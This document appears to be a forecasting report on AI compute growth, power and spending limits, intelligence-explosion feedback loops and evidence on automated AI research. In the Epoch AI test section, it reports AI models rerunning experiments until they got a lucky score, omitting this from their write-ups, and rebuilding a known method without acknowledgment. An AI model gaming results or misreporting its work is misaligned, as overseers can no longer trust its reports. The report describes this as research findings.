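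The amount of electricity the trend requires becomes implausible in 2030, when the United States would have to add 118 GW for AI in a single year, nearly a quarter of everything it generates today. The spending becomes implausible at about the same time. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that spending an average of 3.6% of GDP a year would make the AI buildout larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms. The trend passes that level in 2027. By 2030 the five companies would be spending a larger share of GDP than all US private investment accounts for today, including housing and factories.

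The spending figures are rough because some of the five companies' capex is unrelated to AI and other companies also build AI data centers. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, the 118 GW added in 2030 would cost $4.8 trillion, or 13% of GDP instead of 22%. That is still more than three times the average needed to exceed the earlier booms.

Comparing the spending with US output can also mislead. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Much of the physical work takes place abroad, so world totals are in some ways a better comparison. The world economy is roughly four times the size of the US economy, and the world generates about seven times as much electricity as the US. AI would reach the same shares of world totals two and a half to three years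 later, which would move the limit to about 2032 or 2033.

The economy might also grow faster, which would delay the point at which capex reaches 20% of US GDP. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even 10% growth after inflation would cause a delay of only about seven months. Growth of 30%, which Aschenbrenner thought possible in the coming decade, would cause a delay of about three years.

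Construction forecasts imply slower growth than the table does. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 GW of US capacity by 2032, while the trend in the table reaches that level in spring 2030. Capacity would grow about 1.4-fold a year from 14 GW at the end of 2025 to 183 GW at the end of 2032. With better chips, compute would then roughly double each year. JP Morgan, cited by the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), projects that the industry will build 122 GW of data centers from 2026 to 2030. Even if AI used all of it, AI's power would grow only about 1.5-fold a year from the world total of 20 GW.

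Spending forecasts vary more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects total AI capital spending of over $10 trillion by the end of the decade. The table's trend adds up to $18 trillion from 2026 to 2030. At the low end, Thoelcke quotes the investor Stephanie Link, who suggested in November 2026 that data center spending through 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of $7 trillion. That would keep annual spending close to the 2026 level. All these forecasts may prove too low, as Epoch AI's 2024 projection of the power available for AI apparently did.

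Compute would keep growing even if AI's shares of electricity and output leveled off. Better chips alone would increase it by about 40% a year, and any economic growth would add to that.

### OpenAI's own projections

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how OpenAI's compute would grow if the company followed its spending projections through 2030, as reported in 2025, and operations per dollar kept improving at the 2018–2025 rate. They found that compute would grow close to its earlier trend until about 2028, after which growth would slow. In their model, which assumes that AI progress depends on compute, the slowdown delays some capabilities by several years.

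OpenAI has since raised its projections. In February 2026 it was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030 (The Manila Times, 2026, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030*). By July the figure was about $750 billion, an increase that OODA Loop (2026) attributes to new agreements with cloud companies. An OpenAI presentation from that month gives $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. But that total covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

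These totals aren't broken down by year, but comparing them with the earlier trend shows roughly when growth would have to slow. Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's compute spending at about $13 billion a year in mid-2025. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $138 billion in 2028, $305 billion in 2029 and $670 billion in 2030, for a five-year total of $1.2 trillion.

The February projection fits this trend only through 2028. By then OpenAI would have spent $230 billion, leaving $370 billion for 2029 and 2030, or $185 billion a year. The July total could cover the trend through 2029, but that would leave about $320 billion for 2030, only slightly more than in 2029. The higher total would therefore delay the slowdown by about a year. If OpenAI spent more than $13 billion in 2025, the slowdown would come earlier.

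OpenAI could also reach $856 billion by roughly doubling its compute spending every year. But it would then spend about $450 billion on compute in 2030, well above the $350 billion in revenue that the same presentation forecasts for that year. A slowdown near the end of the decade would fit the revenue forecast better.

The later years of these projections are weak evidence, because OpenAI keeps revising them. Forecasts listed by The Decoder for the company's total cash burn from 2025 through 2029 rose from about $34 billion in early 2025 to $116 billion that autumn and $226 billion in early 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) then reported in December that the company's burn for 2026 would be about 80% above its earlier forecast.

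## The view that AI will enlarge its own supply of chips and power

AI could take over some of the work of designing chips and building factories and power plants, which the case for a slowdown assumes people will keep doing at roughly today's pace. More compute would then make AI more capable, and more capable AI could supply still more compute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) made this argument in detail in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organization Forethought. They describe one feedback loop in software and two in hardware, and think the hardware loops could speed up AI progress even if the software loop proved too weak to do so.

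### The 2023 model

The argument grew out of a model that Tom Davidson built for the funder Open Philanthropy. An earlier forecast, the "Bio Anchors" report, assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady rates. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) made both rates depend on research spending and on how much of the research AI could do.

In the model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. AI takes over some tasks in software and hardware research, which speeds up both and raises the effective compute of the next run. Research spending also rises as AI becomes more valuable. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, companies were spending about $100 billion a year on hardware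 research and $20 billion on AI software research, so they could increase their spending substantially.

Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Closing that gap would take almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew 100-fold a year. He expected it to take about three years, with a 15% chance of less than one year and a 40% chance of more than five. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a web version of his model in which readers can change the assumptions.

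The model's inputs are out of date. In early 2023 Davidson put AI's economic impact at under $100 billion a year, and OpenAI alone now has annualized revenue of about $50 billion. Later work kept the model's structure, in which AI speeds up hardware and software research and its economic value pays for more of both.

### Three loops

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
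| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using finished models | About 3 months to train a new model | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | The computing power of each chip | Many months to adapt fabs and print enough new chips | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new fabs | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and existing fabs then make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the fabs. This loop also includes power plants, because the extra chips need electricity.

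Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first because the work happens entirely on computers and AI developers can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from specialist to specialist at companies outside AI. The tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

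The delays follow the same order. A fab can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but the new chips make little difference until there are many of them. Davidson and colleagues estimated from Nvidia's revenue growth that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer to have an effect because ASML has to build the new machines and chip manufacturers have to install them.

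AI could shorten all these delays as it improves. But it will also take over the tasks in each loop gradually, and Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* gives this as another reason to expect a less sudden change.

### How far each loop could run

The last column of the table comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note also by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025). The note measures how much effective compute could grow and leaves out limits that people might impose, such as regulation.

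For software, they compared AI with the human brain, which they estimated uses 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. A model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, about the size Epoch AI projects for 2030, would use 100,000 times as much. If each of its operations were as useful as one in the brain, better software could reduce the computation needed by at least that factor. Software could also improve on the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Davidson estimated that this adds another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹², for a total between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, with a midpoint of 10¹³.

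The chip estimate starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. The limit allows about 3×10²⁰ erasures per joule, so at roughly ten erasures for each 8-bit operation, a chip could perform at most 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule. Davidson and colleagues put current chips at about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. The present type of chip can improve only about 200-fold. At the recent pace of 40% a year, chips would achieve that 200-fold improvement in 16 years and reach Landauer's limit in 44.

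For chip production, the note assumed that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold, which would bring the combined increase to 300,000-fold. Collecting all the sun's energy from space would multiply that by another billion. AI has already used a little of this room, since the world's AI chips needed 20 GW at the end of 2025, about 0.6% of the electricity the world generates.

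A thousandfold increase in effective compute has improved AI models about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Software could provide about four more such steps, chip technology two, and chip production on Earth about two. The software estimate is the weakest, because it depends on how useful a computer's operations are compared with the brain's. None of these limits is likely to matter by 2030, but diminishing returns and construction delays could slow progress much sooner.

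### Three kinds of acceleration

Davidson and colleagues think the loops would add to one another, since AI would keep improving software after it started to improve chips. That gives three likely kinds of acceleration, which they call intelligence explosions:

- In a *software* intelligence explosion, better software is enough by itself, and AI progress speeds up on the chips that already exist.
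- In an *AI-technology* intelligence explosion, AI has to improve both software and chip designs, but people can still do the physical work.
- In a *full-stack* intelligence explosion, AI and robots also have to build more chips.

The three could happen in sequence, or only some might happen. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before software reaches the limit of its improvement. In the "bumpy" scenario, a smaller burst of software progress fades, and growth picks up again later. The "gradual" scenario has no early burst. The supply of chips and power matters most in the last two scenarios, because in them AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

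Wider loops would also involve more countries. A software explosion would probably start in the United States, which has most of the AI compute and most of the leading developers. Better chips would require the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion could favor China and the Gulf states, which can expand their industry quickly.

### When a single loop accelerates

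Whether a loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists often describe this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the amount by which it improves each year, and L the research effort:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

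The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of yearly progress to research effort: 1% more effort brings about λ% more progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ ÷ A = L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is positive and research effort stays the same, growth slows as algorithms improve. To keep growth steady, research effort has to keep rising, and each doubling of L then brings λ/β doublings of A.

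If AI does all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) also doubles the research effort AI can supply (L), the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ/β is above one, meaning that each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency. If the ratio is below one, automation still gives progress an initial boost, but growth slows afterwards.

For software, Davidson and Houlden estimated this ratio at 1.2 in 2025, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If β were 0.5, every tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the growth rate by about a quarter at a ratio of 1.2, but halve it at a ratio of 0.4. Davidson and colleagues estimated about a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate progress by itself.

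The historical record is better for chips. Each doubling of hardware research has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. That figure counts all research inputs, including equipment, and AI would at first supply only the thinking. Progress may also become harder as chips approach physical limits. Davidson and colleagues still think the ratio of computing doublings to research doublings is probably above one, and they give the chip technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself.

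Chip production starts close to the threshold at which growth accelerates. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. Any improvement in the robots' design would make output more than double, while scarce raw materials could make it less than double. Davidson and colleagues estimate an 80% chance that this loop alone would make growth accelerate.

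They put the chance at 75% for software and chip technology together and at 90% for all three loops. If adding a loop never prevents an acceleration, these figures imply an 80% chance that all three loops would accelerate progress if software alone did not (0.40 ÷ 0.50). One reason is that the wider loops can restart the software loop. New chip designs need new algorithms to use them fully, and a larger supply of compute allows further improvements in software.

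The percentages are judgments, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. These obstacles matter more for hardware than for algorithms, because communities can block a building more easily. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

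### When loops act together

Several feedback loops can accelerate progress together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out the general condition for this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research helps the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

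In the model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating only 8% of tasks in every part of the economy would double the long-run growth rate, and automating 13% would make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research has several times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because hardware research has suffered less from diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Since infinite output is impossible, the result is best read as a sign of very fast growth until something outside the model stops it.

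Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition for AI developers. They add up three channels:

- In the *core loop*, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- In the *training loop*, more capable AI brings in more income, which pays for more training compute and data, which make AI more capable.
- In the *research loop*, the extra income pays for more compute for experiments and AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms and so to more capable AI.

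Here "income" can mean the output of the whole economy or the revenue of one company. The strength of each channel is the product of the elasticities along it. The values below are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Elasticity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| a: yearly algorithmic progress to existing efficiency | 0.5 |
| b: yearly algorithmic progress to AI capabilities | 0.6 |
| c: capabilities to algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 |
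| d: capabilities to training compute and data | 0.6 |
| e: income to capabilities | 0.5 |
| f: yearly algorithmic progress to research compute | 0.4 |

The first elasticity, a, equals 1−β in the equation above. Progress accelerates without outside help if:

bc ÷ (1−a) + de + cef ÷ (1−a) > 1

The core loop contributes 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, the training loop 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the research loop 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. No single loop or pair of loops reaches one, but all three add up to 1.1, so progress accelerates.

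The division by 1−a accounts for effects that build up over time. If a is 0.5, keeping yearly research output 1% higher eventually makes algorithms 2% more efficient. The formula applies only if a is below one and the training loop is too weak to accelerate progress on its own.

Unlike the chip production loop that Forethought describes, the economic channels in this formula don't require robots, because the income can pay people to build fabs and data centers, as it does today. The formula also has no separate term for AI that designs better chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include hardware research in their model, which makes it closer to the original argument.

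### Bottlenecks

The elasticities may not stay constant. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI made that step 1,000 times as efficient, the whole process would become only about twice as efficient, because the first step would use as much compute as before. A 1% improvement in the second step raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at the start, but by only about 0.001% after the 1,000-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think effects like this are likely to produce temporary "growth spurts".

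In the invented case, a bottleneck that lowered b from 0.6 to 0.4 would end the acceleration, because it would cut the total from 1.1 to 0.9. The same could happen in hardware if AI sped up chip design but not fab construction.

The 13% threshold does not account for bottlenecks because it relies on the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard economic formula that keeps elasticities constant. Applied to the two training steps, the formula would predict a 32-fold gain in efficiency. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Whether it does then depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks it is worst at, which for chips and power are probably physical.

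Research may also be hard to divide among very many AI researchers. In Jones's equation, each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. With λ at 0.6, for example, 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress 63 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time. It still finds a technological explosion probable, but possibly later than standard models suggest.

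### Acceleration without a date

If the condition is met, growth will speed up, but it may take many years to become fast. In the invented case, suppose that algorithmic efficiency starts out growing threefold a year and compute 1.4-fold. With all three loops, after about 13 years efficiency would be growing ninefold a year and compute twofold. With only the core loop and a fixed amount of compute, efficiency growth would slow from threefold to 1.7-fold a year in less than five years.

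If growth started more slowly, with efficiency rising 10% a year and compute 3%, doubling those growth rates would take about 150 years at the same elasticities. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise warn that explosive growth could take "many decades" to play out if the feedback loops are only just strong enough to produce it.

The formula also ignores construction time by assuming that income becomes working compute immediately. Edelman and Ho estimate that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, so one that a chip manufacturer commits to in 2027 would open in 2031 or 2032. Unless AI shortens these delays soon, the chip production loop can add little to the supply of compute before 2030. Better chip designs could help earlier because existing fabs can produce them.

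### The unmeasured economic loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimated only the core loop and found it currently too weak to accelerate progress on its own. For progress to accelerate, the economic loops would have to make up the shortfall, and nobody has calibrated them to test whether they do. That would require estimating five more elasticities, including how much income responds to better AI.

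There is little direct evidence on that response. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI developers' own revenue has grown around threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of the developers' spending. For now, the economic loop therefore depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn.

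The loop also works differently for one company than for the whole industry. A developer can spend extra revenue on chips that someone else was using, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but the industry as a whole has to build more.

The formula assumes that 1% more income buys 1% more new compute. If chips and power were scarce, some of the extra money would go to higher prices. If 1% more income bought only 0.5% more compute and data, the two economic contributions in the invented case would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and from 0.2 to 0.1, and the total would fall from 1.1 to 0.85. The acceleration would then fail even though AI was just as good at research and just as profitable.

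## The view that better software matters more than more hardware

A developer can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has, so software progress avoids the construction delays and high prices that hold back new hardware. If AI took over software research, it might therefore advance very fast on a nearly fixed stock of chips, and new fabs and power plants would arrive too late to matter much. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case for Forethought in 2025, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

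### Software as extra hardware

Suppose a developer reserves 100,000 H100-equivalents to run AI researchers, and each copy of the AI needs four of them to work as fast as a person. The developer can run 25,000 copies. If someone finds a way to run the same model with half the compute, the same chips can run 50,000. Adding 25,000 copies without that improvement would take another 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $5 billion and use about 160 megawatts at New Carlisle's cost and power per chip.

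Efficiency has been improving at least as fast as the supply of chips has been growing. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was falling 3.2-fold a year (cited in Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). That estimate has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 and excludes gains from better hardware.

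### The returns parameter

Eth and Davidson measure the strength of the software loop by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It corresponds to λ/β in Jones's equation. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above one, and more time if r is below one.

The table shows the effect for a hypothetical case in which the first doubling takes one month. That is about eight times as fast as between 2012 and 2023, when the training efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months.

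| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 month | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 11 days | 6 months |
| 2.0 | 1 month | 1.3 days | 3 months |

Even with r at 0.8, software becomes 1,000 times as efficient in about two years, less time than it takes to build a new leading-edge fab. Chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year would take seven and a half years to increase 1,000-fold. Software could therefore outpace hardware for a while without self-sustaining acceleration, if automation gives it a large enough initial boost.

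The table uses the simplifying assumption that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1). If they duplicate some of each other's work, doubling times change more gradually. The table also leaves out the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. Developers could shorten that delay by using some of the efficiency gains to train faster. With an algorithm that needs a quarter of the compute, a developer could train the same model in about three weeks, but would give up the better model it could have trained in three months. Fine-tuning an existing model takes less time than training a new one.

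Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4, based on several areas of AI. Tadepalli also lists estimates by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess and by Ho and Whitfill for language models and computer vision:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
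| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Language models are the most relevant of these fields, and the only one whose whole range of estimates for r is above one. But AI companies were adding chips as well as researchers during the years these estimates cover. Some of the progress may have come from running more experiments, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips stayed fixed.

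### The size of a software burst

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how far such a burst could go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model combines the initial boost from automation, the value of r and the distance to the limits of software. They gave about a 60% chance that the burst would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both better software and more compute. The estimates apply only once AI can do all of AI research.

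Davidson and colleagues say that effective compute has been doubling about every three months. At that rate, three years of progress is 12 doublings, or a 4,000-fold gain, and ten years is 40 doublings, or a trillionfold gain. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that software has about a trillionfold improvement left, though the midpoint in their research note on physical limits is ten times higher. On either estimate, a burst of ten years' progress would have to stay fast almost to the limit, where further improvements should be hardest to find.

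### Cheaper and more capable AI labor

Using a single r assumes that many copies of a weak AI are equivalent to fewer copies of a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, thinks this is implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students could replace a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of software progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

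Efficiency gains add AI workers, but only for tasks that AI can already do. People still have to do the rest, and their work increasingly limits the whole project. How strongly it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks can increase research output at most sixfold, however many AI workers are added. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold.

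Capability gains raise this maximum but add no workers. If a developer has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more, a more capable AI can at most double research output, because the developer would have to spread the same AI labor over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress, and the slower one determines whether growth accelerates.

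Tadepalli estimates a version of r for each. For efficiency, he divides two growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The rates are logarithmic and correspond to growth of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The 95% interval for the result is 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. The resulting capability returns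 are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The central estimates of both returns are above one, but the estimate for efficiency is only slightly above. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. He does not treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from different periods.

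Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. No draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. One of the estimates that Tadepalli combines is far below the others. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on training at a larger scale. Gains that did not depend on scale were only about 9% a year. If that rate applied to future research on a fixed stock of chips, the software loop would be much too weak to accelerate.

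Tadepalli's model counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, not experimental or training compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. If experiments are the bottleneck, the 49% estimate is too high. The estimate could also be too low, because the model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task.

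### AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at automated research inside a leading developer. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

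The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks.

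According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and AI assistance increased that pace by roughly two-thirds.

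Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. But Anthropic's own data point to a similar figure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

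METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. But a doubled pace doesn't show that r is above one. A useful research tool can speed up progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely, and Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed during this period.

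Even at the doubled pace, people could still be doing most of the work. In Tadepalli's model, if AI labor is plentiful, research output doubles once AI can do about a quarter of research tasks.

### A test of invention

Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

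GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower and seemed to copy existing techniques. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not match its results. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them.

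The test covers a single invention, and the models had far less compute than a developer could give them. Still, it shows the kind of work that METR's estimate for well-specified tasks might miss. If people have to check every result and supply the original ideas, there is a limit to how much more copies of the AI can speed up research. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better on the test than models from a year ago would have, so this limit may not last.

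### A six-week delay in training

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length.

A pause in pretraining delays progress by less than the length of the pause because smaller-scale research continues. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, research during a six-week pause reduces the compute needed for a given result by about a tenth. A training run planned for 90 days would then take 81, making up nine of the 42 days lost. At twice that rate of improvement, the run would take 73 days, making up 17.

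Other effects could recover more of the lost time. Anthropic can use the chips reserved for the training run to test ideas or to run AI researchers. Rival developers are still training models, and one of them may reach dangerous capabilities first. If those capabilities are several models away, Anthropic has time to catch up with its original schedule.

The estimate comes from a model, so it depends on assumptions about AI research and is not independent evidence for them. A pause that also took chips away from experiments and AI researchers would probably cause a longer delay, because it would slow the software research that makes up for lost time.

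## Whether electric power can be added fast enough

New chips need electricity however fast algorithms improve, and forecasters disagree by a factor of two about how much data center capacity builders will add in 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 43 GW worldwide. Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter, called that too aggressive and expected about 25 GW. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) defended the forecast for SemiAnalysis in *Datacenters 2027*, whose headline gave the figure as 50 GW.

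SemiAnalysis's main evidence is a list of 40 campuses with more than 24 GW of capacity due in 2027. Most are more than half built and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. These campuses would almost reach Gerstner's total by themselves, so Gerstner can be right only if many of them run late or if builders finish very little elsewhere. But SemiAnalysis's forecast requires another 19 to 26 GW from sites that are smaller or less advanced. It counts 60 GW under construction in all.

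SemiAnalysis says its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 data centers through property records, permits, power usage, public-records requests and satellite images. Satellite images can show that a building has its cooling equipment, but not that the utility will deliver full power on the promised day. SemiAnalysis sells the data, so it has reason both to promote its forecasts and to get them right. Gerstner's figure is less well supported. According to SemiAnalysis, he called it a hunch.

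### What the dispute means for compute

If AI's power needs grow 1.8-fold in 2026, in line with the trend, the world's AI chips will need about 36 GW by the end of the year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects more than three-quarters of new data center capacity through 2030 to go to AI servers (O'Sullivan 2026, *Data centers and AI*). The table uses a share of exactly three-quarters for 2027 and assumes that chips become 40% more efficient.

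| New capacity in 2027 | Part for AI | Growth of AI power | Growth of AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW (Gerstner) | 19 GW | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 43 GW (SemiAnalysis) | 32 GW | 1.9-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 50 GW (SemiAnalysis headline) | 38 GW | 2.0-fold | 2.9-fold |

AI would need about 29 GW of new capacity in 2027 for compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. SemiAnalysis forecasts more than that. Gerstner forecasts less, though compute would still double, and it would grow 2.4-fold if AI used all 25 GW in that forecast.

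### Forecasts to 2030

Longer-term forecasts usually give electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A load of 1 GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so dividing by 8.76 gives the average power in gigawatts. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put data center use at 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's November forecast for 2030 was roughly 1,000 TWh. The market research company Gartner (2026) expected over 1,200 TWh.

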